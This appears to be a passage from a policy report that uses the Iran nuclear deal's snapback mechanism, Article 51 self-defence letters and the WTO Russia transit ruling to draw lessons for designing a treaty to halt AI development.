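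Iran would have little trouble writing the statement of reasons. Evans argued in 2021, before these attacks, that Iran's grounds were already more defensible than those in the earlier cases. The bombing of a nuclear facility is also more plainly connected to the NPT than a military exercise is. Iran may have stayed in the treaty because it still sees some value in membership, or because threatening to leave is more useful than leaving. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran remained committed to not building nuclear weapons but might leave the treaty in response to military and political threats.

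The notice period may discourage Iran from formally withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it would give Iran's enemies three months' warning and a reason to strike again. A government that feared attacks on its data centres could likewise leave an AI halt treaty without giving notice.

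## The Iran nuclear deal's dispute steps and the return of UN sanctions

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a divided Security Council helps the state that is leaving, because the withdrawal takes effect unless the Council agrees on a response. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a divided Council would instead help a participant that reported a serious breach, because UN sanctions on Iran would return 30 days after the report unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a report in August 2025. More than a year later, Russia and China still denied that any sanctions had returned.

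Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Among other limits, it agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years; weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. In return, the others agreed to lift UN sanctions and their own nuclear-related sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal six days after its conclusion and made the deal's provision for restoring UN sanctions legally binding.

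### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

| Step | Time allowed | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commission | 15 days | Any participant may bring a complaint to this body of all the participants. |
| Foreign ministers | 15 days | Any participant may refer an unresolved complaint to them. |
| Advisory Board | 15 days, alongside the ministers or instead of them | Either side may ask for a non-binding opinion from three members, one from each side and one independent. |
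| Joint Commission again | 5 days | It considers the board's opinion. |
| Notice to the Security Council | 30 days | UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. |

Without extensions, a complaint could lead to restored sanctions in 65 days. The commission's rules, hosted online by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required it to meet within a week of any request, or within three days if the matter was urgent. Iran could not prolong the talks alone, because the commission and the ministers could extend their deadlines only by consensus. But the deal did not limit the number or length of extensions, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) pointed out.

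If the complaining state was still dissatisfied and deemed the issue "significant non-performance", it could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. Its notice had to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps. The procedure thus left the final judgement to the complaining state, through a self-judging clause, but also required consultation, a waiting period and a limited statement of reasons.

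### The reversed default

Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new UN sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could restore them by vetoing that proposal, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it. The Council could still "decide otherwise" through another resolution, but the complaining state could veto that too if it was a permanent member.

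If, within ten days of the notice, no Council member had proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president had to propose one. If the Council adopted no such resolution, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Diplomats call this return of sanctions "snapback".

The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone. Germany could start the 30 days, but it has no veto, so its complaint would have restored sanctions only if a permanent member vetoed the resolution to keep them lifted or the resolution got too few votes. Iran could also bring complaints, but its only useful remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments, and the deal includes its statement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds for doing so.

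Once the 30 days had begun, the state that gave notice could stop the process by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. Iran therefore had to satisfy that state, regardless of what the other Council members thought of Iran's conduct.

The power to restore sanctions would also end when Resolution 2231 expired. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the sanctions had already returned.

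### The American exit and Iran's response

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 without using the dispute steps, and then restored its own sanctions. If it had stayed and complained, it could have brought back the UN sanctions in about two months. It would have had little evidence of a breach, since the reports of Iranian non-performance that the Europeans later cited began in July 2019. But the resolution required only that a participant believe there was a breach. By leaving, the United States avoided up to 35 days of talks but, in the view of most other governments, lost the right to start the 30-day clock.

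In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop implementing some of its commitments. It said the deal allowed this, and in 2025 its UN delegate still maintained that Iran had not breached the agreement. The deal's text gives this claim some support, because it records that Iran would treat restored American or European sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part" and does not specify how far such a response may go. China's delegate accepted Iran's argument, saying that American pressure had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance.

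However, the deal's dispute article allows a participant to stop performing its commitments only after taking its complaint through the earlier steps. Whether Iran had done so is also disputed. The Europeans described their January 2020 referral as the first ever, while Iran replied, in a letter hosted by the IAEA, that use of the procedure began earlier.

Iran's later steps also went far beyond its first ones. The three European governments' notice to the Council, forwarded in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), cites reports by the IAEA's inspectors that Iran had 372 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 4.5 per cent in November 2019, against a limit of 300 kilograms. By May 2025 it had 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 409 kilograms at up to 60 per cent. The inspectors had also lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich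 uranium, Iran had made. The deal's wording does not require a response like Iran's to be proportionate or reversible, although the law on countermeasures generally does.

### How a fifteen-day stage lasted five years

Britain, France and Germany referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. Under the deal's timetable, UN sanctions could have returned by late March. But the participants extended the first stage nine days after the referral and extended it indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The commission met on 26 February, and the foreign ministers met that December.

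Talks on bringing both Iran and the United States back into compliance followed in 2021 and 2022. The Europeans said that Iran rejected two compromise texts, one in March 2022 and one in August 2022, but they did not go to the Security Council after either refusal.

The Europeans had good reason to hesitate, because giving notice would probably have destroyed the agreement they were trying to save. Iran had said it would stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, and the Europeans could not restore only some of the sanctions as a warning. They could carry out the threat only once, and it was more useful to them unused while they still hoped for a settlement. The short deadlines therefore put little pressure on Iran as long as everyone preferred an extension.

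### The American notice of August 2020

The United States tried to restore the UN sanctions two years after it left the deal. On 14 August 2020, it first asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, while Russia and China voted against and the other eleven members abstained, according to the Arms Control Association. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a notice of significant non-performance, which needed no majority.

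Craft, the American ambassador to the UN, forwarded the notice in *Letter dated 20 August 2020* (2020). In the notice, the United States acted as "one of the JCPOA participants" that the resolution names. The next day, Craft circulated the legal argument in *Letter dated 21 August 2020* (2020), which accused those who disagreed of replacing the resolution's plain text with "silent conditions" that would let a state's later policy decisions cancel its rights.

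This argument had some basis in the text, because Resolution 2231 names the United States in its list of participants and does not provide for removing anyone. But only a "participant State" may give notice, and the United States had announced the end of its participation in 2018. The American reading would also let a state abandon all of its commitments and still punish another participant for breaking its own.

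Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020) recorded that thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to the Council's president to oppose the move. They included Britain, France and Germany, which shared many of the American concerns about Iran. The resolution required the president to propose a draft and hold a vote if nobody else proposed one. But on 25 August the Indonesian president, Dian Triansyah Djani, said that he was "not in the position to take further action" because the members did not agree (Reuters' *UN council president says no further action on US sanctions move* (2020)). A week later his successor, from Niger, took the same position (The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020)).

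The Council never voted on the notice. In the United States' view this made no difference, because without a new resolution the sanctions would return automatically on 20 September 2020. Other governments acted as if the sanctions had not returned. By September 2025 even the American delegate was describing them as due to return, which would have made no sense if they had been in force since 2020.

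Because of the reversed default, restoring sanctions no longer required a majority, but other governments still had to accept that a valid notice had started the countdown. Resolution 2231 did not say who would decide whether a notice was valid. The two presidents had no clear basis in the text for refusing a vote, and their refusal held because nearly every member agreed with it. An AI treaty with an automatic default would need to specify who may give notice, and whether a state that has left the agreement still may.

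### Thirty days in 2025

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify its stockpile. In July, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend Resolution 2231 for a limited time, which would also extend their power to restore sanctions. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) lists their conditions, which were that Iran resume negotiations, meet its obligations to the IAEA and address concerns about its highly enriched uranium. On 8 August, in a letter published by the UK government (2025), the three countries gave Iran until the end of the month.

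With the expiry date approaching, the Europeans could not keep waiting, as they had since 2020, without an extension. The 30 days had to run out before 18 October, so they had to give notice by about the middle of September or permanently lose the power to restore UN sanctions. Iran had not met their conditions for an extension, and they gave notice on 28 August.

On 9 September, twelve days after the notice, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation. Russia said it covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those that had been bombed. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect, since the July offer had produced no such agreement. But this is not conclusive, because Iran also had other reasons to deal with the inspectors after the June attacks.

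On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

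Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026, but the Council rejected this on 26 September by the same numbers. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* summarizes the debate over whether Iran had done enough. Russia said that Iran had made serious progress on all three European conditions. France replied that Iran had not resumed cooperation with the inspectors or revealed the location of some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and that it had offered "intermediate options" instead of talks with the United States. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but wanted concrete steps with dates, and Slovenia wanted precise conditions for any extension.

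The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). Some governments therefore give 28 September as the date the sanctions returned.

The three European governments had a strong bargaining position because the sanctions would return automatically, without further action from them. The Cairo agreement had some value, but a partial deal was difficult because the resolution allowed only full relief or a full return of sanctions. A short extension in exchange for inspections at named sites might have worked, but the Council would have had to pass a new resolution within days.

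Iran may also have doubted that concessions would protect it. The Europeans wanted it to negotiate with the United States, which had bombed it three months earlier, and they could not promise that there would be no further attacks. China urged the United States to rule out further attacks. North Korea had been able to suspend its own withdrawal notice in 1993, but Iran had to persuade the governments that had started the countdown to sanctions to stop it.

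### Why Russia, China and Iran reject the result

Their first objection is that Britain, France and Germany had lost the right to give notice by breaking the deal themselves. Russia called them "chronic violators", and France denied ever violating its obligations. Unlike the United States in 2020, the three had never left the deal. The text of Resolution 2231 does not require a participant to have kept its own commitments before it can complain. Such a rule would let an accused state block almost any notice with a counter-accusation, but without it, a participant that has failed to deliver the promised benefits can still punish the other side for reacting.

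The second objection is about the dispute steps. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said that the notice broke the deal's procedure. Before the notice was sent, Russia and China had rejected the claim that the three European states validly started that procedure in 2020. Under the deal, a complaining state is expected to describe how it tried to exhaust the earlier steps, whereas the resolution only "encourages" participants to use them. The British delegate argued that a notice from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance "is all that is required". The Europeans nevertheless gave a long account of their efforts. They did not mention an opinion from the Advisory Board, but that step was optional and Iran could have requested it too.

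Russia, China and Iran also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and ended the matter. This adds little to the other two objections, because the resolution provides that it does not expire if the old sanctions have returned. They returned three weeks before the expiry date, but only if the notice was valid. Nobody has the authority to decide that for all the parties, so each government applies its own reading.

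### Sanctions without monitors in 2026

The old resolutions also provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations. The reversed default did not cover appointments to either body. Members had to agree on the committee's chair and the panel's experts, and Russia and China refused. In April 2026 they rejected eight candidates for the panel, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). By September the committee still had no chair and could not work.

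The two governments could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 they objected to a meeting on the sanctions committee, and the Council overruled them by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

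On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on extending the expert panel's mandate for another year. The vote count was the same as before, but this time Russia's and China's votes counted as vetoes, so the mandate ended. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had no experts for its whole year. The sanctions had returned because the Council failed to adopt a resolution, and the monitoring ended for the same reason. Drafters who want an automatic penalty to last would have to make the bodies that monitor it continue by default too.

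After the veto, Britain said that the sanctions remained fully in force and bound every UN member. The American delegate said the experts would have exposed forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. France promised to study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility was a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that replaced the UN panel on North Korea, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*.

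The sanctions had not brought the inspectors back to Iran's stockpile either. In September 2026 the IAEA still could not verify what had become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This partly supports the French view that the Cairo agreement was not enough, although Iran might have done more to carry it out if the sanctions had stayed lifted. The United States and Israel had also attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*, Iran's deputy UN ambassador said that Iran had never ruled out diplomacy, but that American attacks and threats during earlier negotiations had created profound distrust.

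## Letters to the Security Council and whether justification restrains states

A state that uses force in self-defence has a lighter duty to explain itself than Britain, France and Germany had under the Iran deal. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States must "immediately" report the measures they take to the Security Council, but only once they have acted.

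The Charter's drafters saw self-defence as a temporary measure that a state could use until the Council took the measures necessary to restore peace. The state would report its actions so that the Council knew it had to step in. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) notes that a 1944 draft on regional arrangements would have kept the Council "fully informed" of activities "undertaken or in contemplation". Article 51 as adopted requires neither full information nor advance notice.

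Article 51 also leaves open what a report must contain. The French version only requires a state to bring its measures to the Council's attention. van den Herik (2019), in *Article 51’s Reporting Requirement as a Space for Legal Argument and Factfulness*, thinks the Russian and Spanish versions may also require only a notification. An ambassador usually sends the Council's president a letter of a page or two, which the UN circulates as a document. The Council does not have to discuss the letter, and nobody has to answer it.

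### The missing report in Nicaragua v. United States

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States before the International Court of Justice for arming the Contras, a rebel force, and mining its harbours. The United States claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours, but it had not reported this to the Security Council. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter, so the Court applied customary law. It held in 1986 that a state can act lawfully in self-defence under that law without reporting, but that the absence of a report could help show whether the state "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence".

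The Court thus treated a government's failure to send a letter as evidence of insincerity. But a letter takes almost no effort to write, and once governments know that not sending one counts against them, insincere governments will send them too.

Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented. A state that acts covertly cannot report it publicly, and he thought it bizarre that only aggressors could act in secret. A state that used a cyberattack to sabotage a rival's training run would face the same choice between secrecy and reporting.

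The Court has never decided whether a state's failure to report to the Security Council makes its self-defence unlawful under the Charter, but governments do not act as if it does. Green notes that the Netherlands supported Turkey's operations against Kurdish militants in 2008, and the European Union and the United States supported France's intervention in Mali in 2013, although neither Turkey nor France had reported.

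A state's letter to the Security Council can be used against it in court years later. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice quoted two American letters from 1987 and 1988 to establish what the United States had claimed when it attacked Iranian oil installations, then rejected the claim. Although the United States also argued its case in its pleadings, the Court held it to the account in the letters.

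### How many letters, and how many answers

States reported to the Security Council far more often after the Nicaragua judgment. *A historical overview of reporting under Article 51* (Sievers and Daws, 2021) counts 16 cases in the 40 years before it and 79 in the 33 years after. Sievers and Daws think the judgment may have contributed. Green adds that the end of the Cold War made the Council more likely to act on a report. The dates alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

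Counts of self-defence letters to the Security Council depend heavily on what is included. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) describes a catalogue of more than 400 communications up to 2018, while Sievers and Daws list about 100 cases. Part of the gap probably arises because Sievers and Daws sometimes count a long series of letters about one conflict as a single case. It is also hard to separate a report from a letter that only warns of possible self-defence.

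Green found 200 reports of self-defence to the Security Council from 1998 to 2013, but 103 of them were nearly identical letters from Iraq about American and British aircraft in its airspace. The other 97 compare with an estimated 141 claims of self-defence in that period. Green concludes that states now report most of their self-defence actions, but his figures support a weaker conclusion. Only 56 of the 97 letters reported something a state had done, about two for every five claims, and some of them covered the same action. States sent the other 41 before using any force, and 39 of those only reserved a right to respond. The estimate of 141 is also rough, because Green derived it from a conflict database that does not record legal claims.

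When states do report, they do so fairly quickly. Ten of the 56 letters arrived on the day the action began and another 21 within a week. Most reports are short, and only about a quarter ran to three pages or more. Only three of the 200 mentioned proportionality, one of the main legal limits on self-defence. Eritrea sent 11 pages in 1998 about its conflict with Ethiopia, but only one line covered its own military response. Cambodia and Thailand gave more detail about a border clash in 2008, but by then the fighting had stopped and both armies had little to lose from disclosure.

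Other states rarely reply to these letters. Green found no formal Council decision from 1998 to 2013 that cited a report, and no Council member that mentioned one in an open meeting. A few states outside the Council did refer to another state's letter, generally to deny an accusation in it. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) similarly finds that most legal positions on the use of force draw no public response. These findings may understate how much states argue, because governments can dispute a war in the Council or in private without citing the letter about it.

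Many governments may not know that a letter exists, since the UN does not routinely alert its members. States at a 2021 meeting complained that the letters were hard to find in time, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2021). Most of them also objected to reading silence as consent, and Mexico has taken the same position in a paper on Article 51. Lewis and colleagues report that scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support a wider right to use force, so an unanswered letter may weaken the limits on using force that it is supposed to help enforce.

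Mexico and Brazil have proposed that all UN members discuss how states apply Article 51. The discussion would cover what letters to the Security Council contain and how to publicize them, but not individual cases, according to a committee report (United Nations, 2025). The proposal was still under revision when the committee's next report was published (United Nations, 2026).

### Three letters from the conflict with Iran

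The United States reported its June 2025 strikes in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025) and a second campaign in the Mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025) summarizes a letter that Iran sent between the two about its missile strike on an American base in Qatar.

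| | United States, June 2025 | Iran, June 2025 | United States, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Five days after the strikes | Public two days after the strike | Ten days after operations began |
| Reason for acting | Iran's nuclear programme and its past attacks | The American strikes on its nuclear sites | Iran's attacks and threats, its missiles and its nuclear programme |
| Legal theory | Collective self-defence of Israel, and protection of American interests | Self-defence | Self-defence and collective self-defence, as part of a continuing armed conflict |

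The June letter added little to what the Council already knew. The American delegate had told it on 22 June that the United States was acting in collective self-defence (Shea (2025), in *Remarks by Ambassador Dorothy Shea at a UNSC Briefing*). The letter names the three sites and the aim of destroying Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Others could check some of its claims, such as Iran's launch of hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. But it gives no figure for Iran's uranium, no evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon and no date by which it might have one. The United States argued instead from Iran's record, saying it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear device unused. A government could make much the same argument about almost any capability it feared, for example after bombing a rival's data centre.

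The legal argument also had gaps. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that collective self-defence requires a request from the state under attack. The letter mentions "close coordination" with Israel but no request. It also describes Israel's first strikes on 13 June as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict, so the United States does not have to show that Iran was attacking Israel, or about to, that day. Iran replied that Article 51 applies only if an armed attack occurs. Iran's own letter fit the text of Article 51 more easily because Iran was responding to strikes that the United States had publicly acknowledged.

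In a March 2026 letter to the Security Council, the United States cited its own June letter as proof that the conflict was already under way. The June letter had called the strikes "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". The March letter dropped that limit and added missile production and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Perhaps in response to criticism, it also addressed the imminence of the threat, which the June letter had not mentioned, but it only asserted that any analysis of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct.

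In both letters, the United States calls its use of force necessary and proportionate. Egypt used the same words in 2017 about air strikes in Libya, according to a table of letters on the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council. The words appear to have become routine since Green's study, though a few letters do not establish a trend. In the June letter, the United States supports the claim with one fact, that it struck only nuclear sites. In the March letter, it gives no supporting facts. *Irans letter to UN Security Council on right of self-defense* (Iravani, 2025) described Iran's attacks on Israel as proportionate because they had hit only military targets and related infrastructure, a claim specific enough for Israel to contest target by target.

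The Council did take a position on part of the 2026 fighting, in a resolution on Iran's strikes against Gulf states. The resolution invoked Article 51, and the Better World Campaign reads it as a finding that those strikes were armed attacks. Russia and China abstained because the resolution ignored the American and Israeli strikes that came first. The United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning its own strikes, so it had no reason to fear a Council ruling against it when it drafted its letters.

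### The case that justification restrains

Letters to the Security Council are poor evidence of whether a duty to explain restrains states, because they come only from states that used or threatened force. Evidence of restraint has to come from inside governments.

Abram Chayes was the State Department's legal adviser in October 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval "quarantine" of Cuba over an air strike on the Soviet missiles there. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974), Chayes argued that the need for a legal justification helped to shape that choice and the way the United States carried it out. The government asked the Organization of American States for authority instead of relying on Article 51. Chayes thought that claiming self-defence against missiles that nobody had fired would have left each state free to decide for itself when to use force. Kennedy had already announced the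 quarantine on television, but the organization voted in favour before the quarantine took effect.

Chayes did not claim that law decided the matter. There were also strong military reasons to start with a quarantine, since an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have missed some of the missiles. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had favoured the air strike, later said that the survival of states was not a matter of law. Chayes had helped write the justification, so he had an interest in showing that it mattered. His account is most persuasive on the form of the measure, because the government had to choose one that other states would vote for.

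Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes extended the argument in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and more often do so because a rule is unclear or they lack the capacity to comply. Treaty partners can then bring a state back into compliance by repeatedly asking it to explain itself, because it needs to stay in good standing with the organizations it depends on. The American and Soviet compliance talks of the 1970s fit this description better than the INF dispute does.

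Ian Johnstone argues in *The Power of Deliberation* (2011) that governments cannot say whatever suits them, because they address an "interpretive community" of diplomats, officials and lawyers who broadly agree on what counts as a plausible legal argument and will discount a bad one. This constraint depends on people reading the argument and responding to it. On Green's evidence, few governments respond publicly to Article 51 letters.

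In his essays of the 1990s on the assemblies that drafted the American and French constitutions, the political theorist Jon Elster observed that speaking in public restrains even cynics, because they have to present their interests as principles. To be believed, a speaker must choose a principle that does not match the interest too closely, and must then accept it when it becomes inconvenient. Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. The American letters on Iran are a weak example, because the United States abandoned the limit in its first letter within nine months and suffered no visible consequences.

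Elster also saw a disadvantage in publicity, because people find it harder to back down from a position they have taken in public. The American framers met behind closed doors, which made it easier for them to change their minds. Similarly, a government that publishes a halt claim may keep defending it after its own analysts begin to doubt it, whereas it could quietly drop a question it had raised privately.

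### The case that it rationalizes

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states act on their interests and use legal language because it takes little effort and silence would look bad. If sincere and insincere states both offer reasons, the reasons don't distinguish them, and the constant flow of justifications is no evidence that law restrains anyone. The growth in brief Article 51 letters after the Nicaragua judgment fits this account well.

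Other critics doubt that legal argument can restrain a government even if everyone takes it seriously. In *From Apology to Utopia* (1989), Martti Koskenniemi argued that a competent lawyer can defend opposite conclusions from the same body of international law. For example, a state can describe a first strike as one more act of defence by claiming that it is part of a continuing armed conflict. But the American and Iranian letters show that some justifications are harder to write than others.

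Van den Herik accepts that necessity and proportionality are vague and proposes to strengthen the procedure around them. Following the lawyer Thomas Franck, she suggests that such principles become definite when institutions give a second opinion on how a state has applied them. She would require reports on every use of force, including force invited by a host government, and would look to the UN's sanctions bodies for ways to examine the reports. This would answer the complaint that nobody reads the letters. But the permanent members would probably resist, and the recent history of the Iran sanctions committee suggests that they could keep a review body from working.

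Monica Hakimi argues in *What Might (Finally) Kill the Jus ad Bellum?* (2021) that the law on the use of force can survive frequent violations and deep disagreement as long as states continue to justify their actions in its terms. Giving reasons keeps their decisions open to challenge, and a state that stopped would deny that others had any standing to ask for its reasons. On her view, the exchange of letters over Iran was worth having even if it changed no military decision. That is a reason to keep a reporting duty, but this benefit is separate from restraining a hasty government, and drafters of a halt treaty should not treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

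### Experiments on having to explain

Psychologists have tested the narrower question of whether people judge differently when they expect to justify their judgement to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical experiment, researchers give everyone the same task, usually one in which people make a known error. They tell a randomly chosen group that it will have to explain its answers, and tell the rest that their answers are anonymous.

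In one such experiment, which Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case. Some saw the incriminating evidence first and others saw it last. Participants who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify it largely avoided this error, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did no better than the first group. Expecting to explain their verdict improved how people took in the evidence, but did not correct impressions they had already formed.

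Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) asked people for their views on disputed political questions and had them write down their thoughts either before or after stating a position. Participants who wrote first, for a listener whose opinions they did not know, considered more sides of the question. When they knew the listener's opinions, they shifted their own views towards the listener's. Participants who had already stated a position used the writing to defend it, and their thinking became more rigid.

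Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought only under quite specific conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must not know their audience's views, and the audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons. It should also care more about how they reached the judgement than about which answer they gave. Even then, thinking harder can make a judgement worse. In some experiments, accountable participants gave more weight to irrelevant details than anonymous participants did.

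Later research has mostly compared kinds of accountability, and its findings qualify the advice to judge people by their reasoning. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that judging reasoning worked better than judging results in simple tasks but lost its advantage in more complex ones. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different conditions in a ten-month tournament on world events. Accountable forecasters beat the others, and those who answered for their accuracy beat those who answered for their reasoning, although the latter shared knowledge more usefully. Neither study repeated the comparison between learning of the duty before and after, so we cannot use them to judge how robust Tetlock's results on timing are.

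The tournament's subject is the closest to government work, but its forecasters gained nothing if a particular country turned out to be dangerous. A government considering an attack has an interest in the answer, and its leaders have usually formed an opinion long before anyone drafts a letter. Governments also divide the work, with a president making the decision and a lawyer writing the explanation. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect earlier duties to work better than later ones, but no way to estimate how much better.

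Officials know about Article 51 before they use force, so in principle they resemble the participants who were told in advance. But they also know from experience that few governments will examine the letter, and they can predict that most of those will respond according to their alignment, with enemies rejecting the reasons and close allies accepting them. The experiments suggest that people in this position will mainly defend what they already think.

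### When a duty to explain could change a decision

To restrain leaders, a duty to explain has to apply before they commit themselves, which may be well before they act. The 60 days that the United States gave Russia over the INF Treaty came too late, because President Trump had already announced the withdrawal. A halt treaty could require a government to submit its grounds before it makes a halt claim in public. If this first stage were private, the government could also withdraw the claim more easily, but other states would have to trust that the exchange was taking place.

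The audience for a justification matters most when it can withhold something the government needs. In 1962 the United States wanted votes from Latin American governments, whereas in 2025 it needed nothing from the Council. For a halt claim, the most useful audience would be states that have the expertise to assess a model and whose co-operation in sanctions or chip controls the claimant wants. They should not depend so heavily on either side that their answer is predictable.

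Someone must also be able to show that the reasons are wrong while there is still time to act on the correction. If a state claims that a named model completed a set of month-long tasks on a given date, others can ask for the tasks and rerun the test, but they can't check in this way a claim that assuming the best about a rival would be catastrophic. Judges can sometimes demand better reasons, as in trade disputes, but a halt treaty between rivals may have no judge. The reasons in the Protective Action Statement that one draft AI agreement would require must also be open to rebuttal in time to act.

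Even a well-designed duty to give reasons is more likely to change the form of a measure than to stop a determined government. It might lead officials to choose a narrower target or wait a few days for a second analysis, particularly if they were already divided. The duty will have the least effect on operations that depend on surprise, such as sabotage, because the government cannot give its reasons to anyone who might warn the target. Beforehand, it could safely consult only states that would keep the secret, and those are usually the allies most inclined to agree.

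## Reasons that judges can review in trade and legal assistance treaties

A government has little reason to explain itself better next time if its letter to the Security Council gets no reply. A World Trade Organization (WTO) member that restricts trade on security grounds faces more scrutiny, because another member can challenge its reasons before a panel of three outsiders.

The main security clause in trade law is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosure would harm those interests.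 The wording dates from 1947, but no WTO panel had to interpret it until Ukraine brought a complaint against Russia in 2016.

### What the panel decided and what it left to Russia

Ukraine complained about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016 Russia required this traffic to go through Belarus, and from July it banned the transit of many goods. It had also restricted some plant and animal products since November 2014. Russia offered no trade argument for these measures. It said that Article XXI was entirely self-judging and that the panel could therefore only record that Russia had invoked it.

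The WTO panel disagreed. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), it considered five questions and treated Russia's own judgement as final on only one, whether the measures were necessary.

| Question | Who decides | Answer in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | Yes, since 2014 |
| Did Russia act during the emergency? | The panel | Yes |
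| Which essential security interests were at stake? | Russia, in good faith | Russia had said just enough |
| Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, by a low standard | Yes |
| Were the measures necessary? | Russia | The panel did not review this |

The panel conceded that the words "which it considers" could grammatically apply to the whole clause. But if they did, the list of situations would limit nothing, since a government could declare an emergency whenever it wanted. The drafting history supported the panel's narrower reading. The United States had proposed the clause, and in 1947 its delegate warned that an exception for anything related to a member's security "would permit anything under the sun".

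The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not qualify. The panel did not ask who was to blame. As evidence, it used UN General Assembly resolutions, one of which recognized an armed conflict, and other countries' sanctions against Russia.

Russia could choose which interests to protect as long as it acted in good faith, but it had to describe them clearly enough to show that they were genuine. A state at war can give less detail, because outsiders can easily guess what it is defending. The further a situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the state must be. By that standard, a government that restricted trade because of a rival's AI training run, with no fighting anywhere, would have to describe the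 interests it was protecting in great detail.

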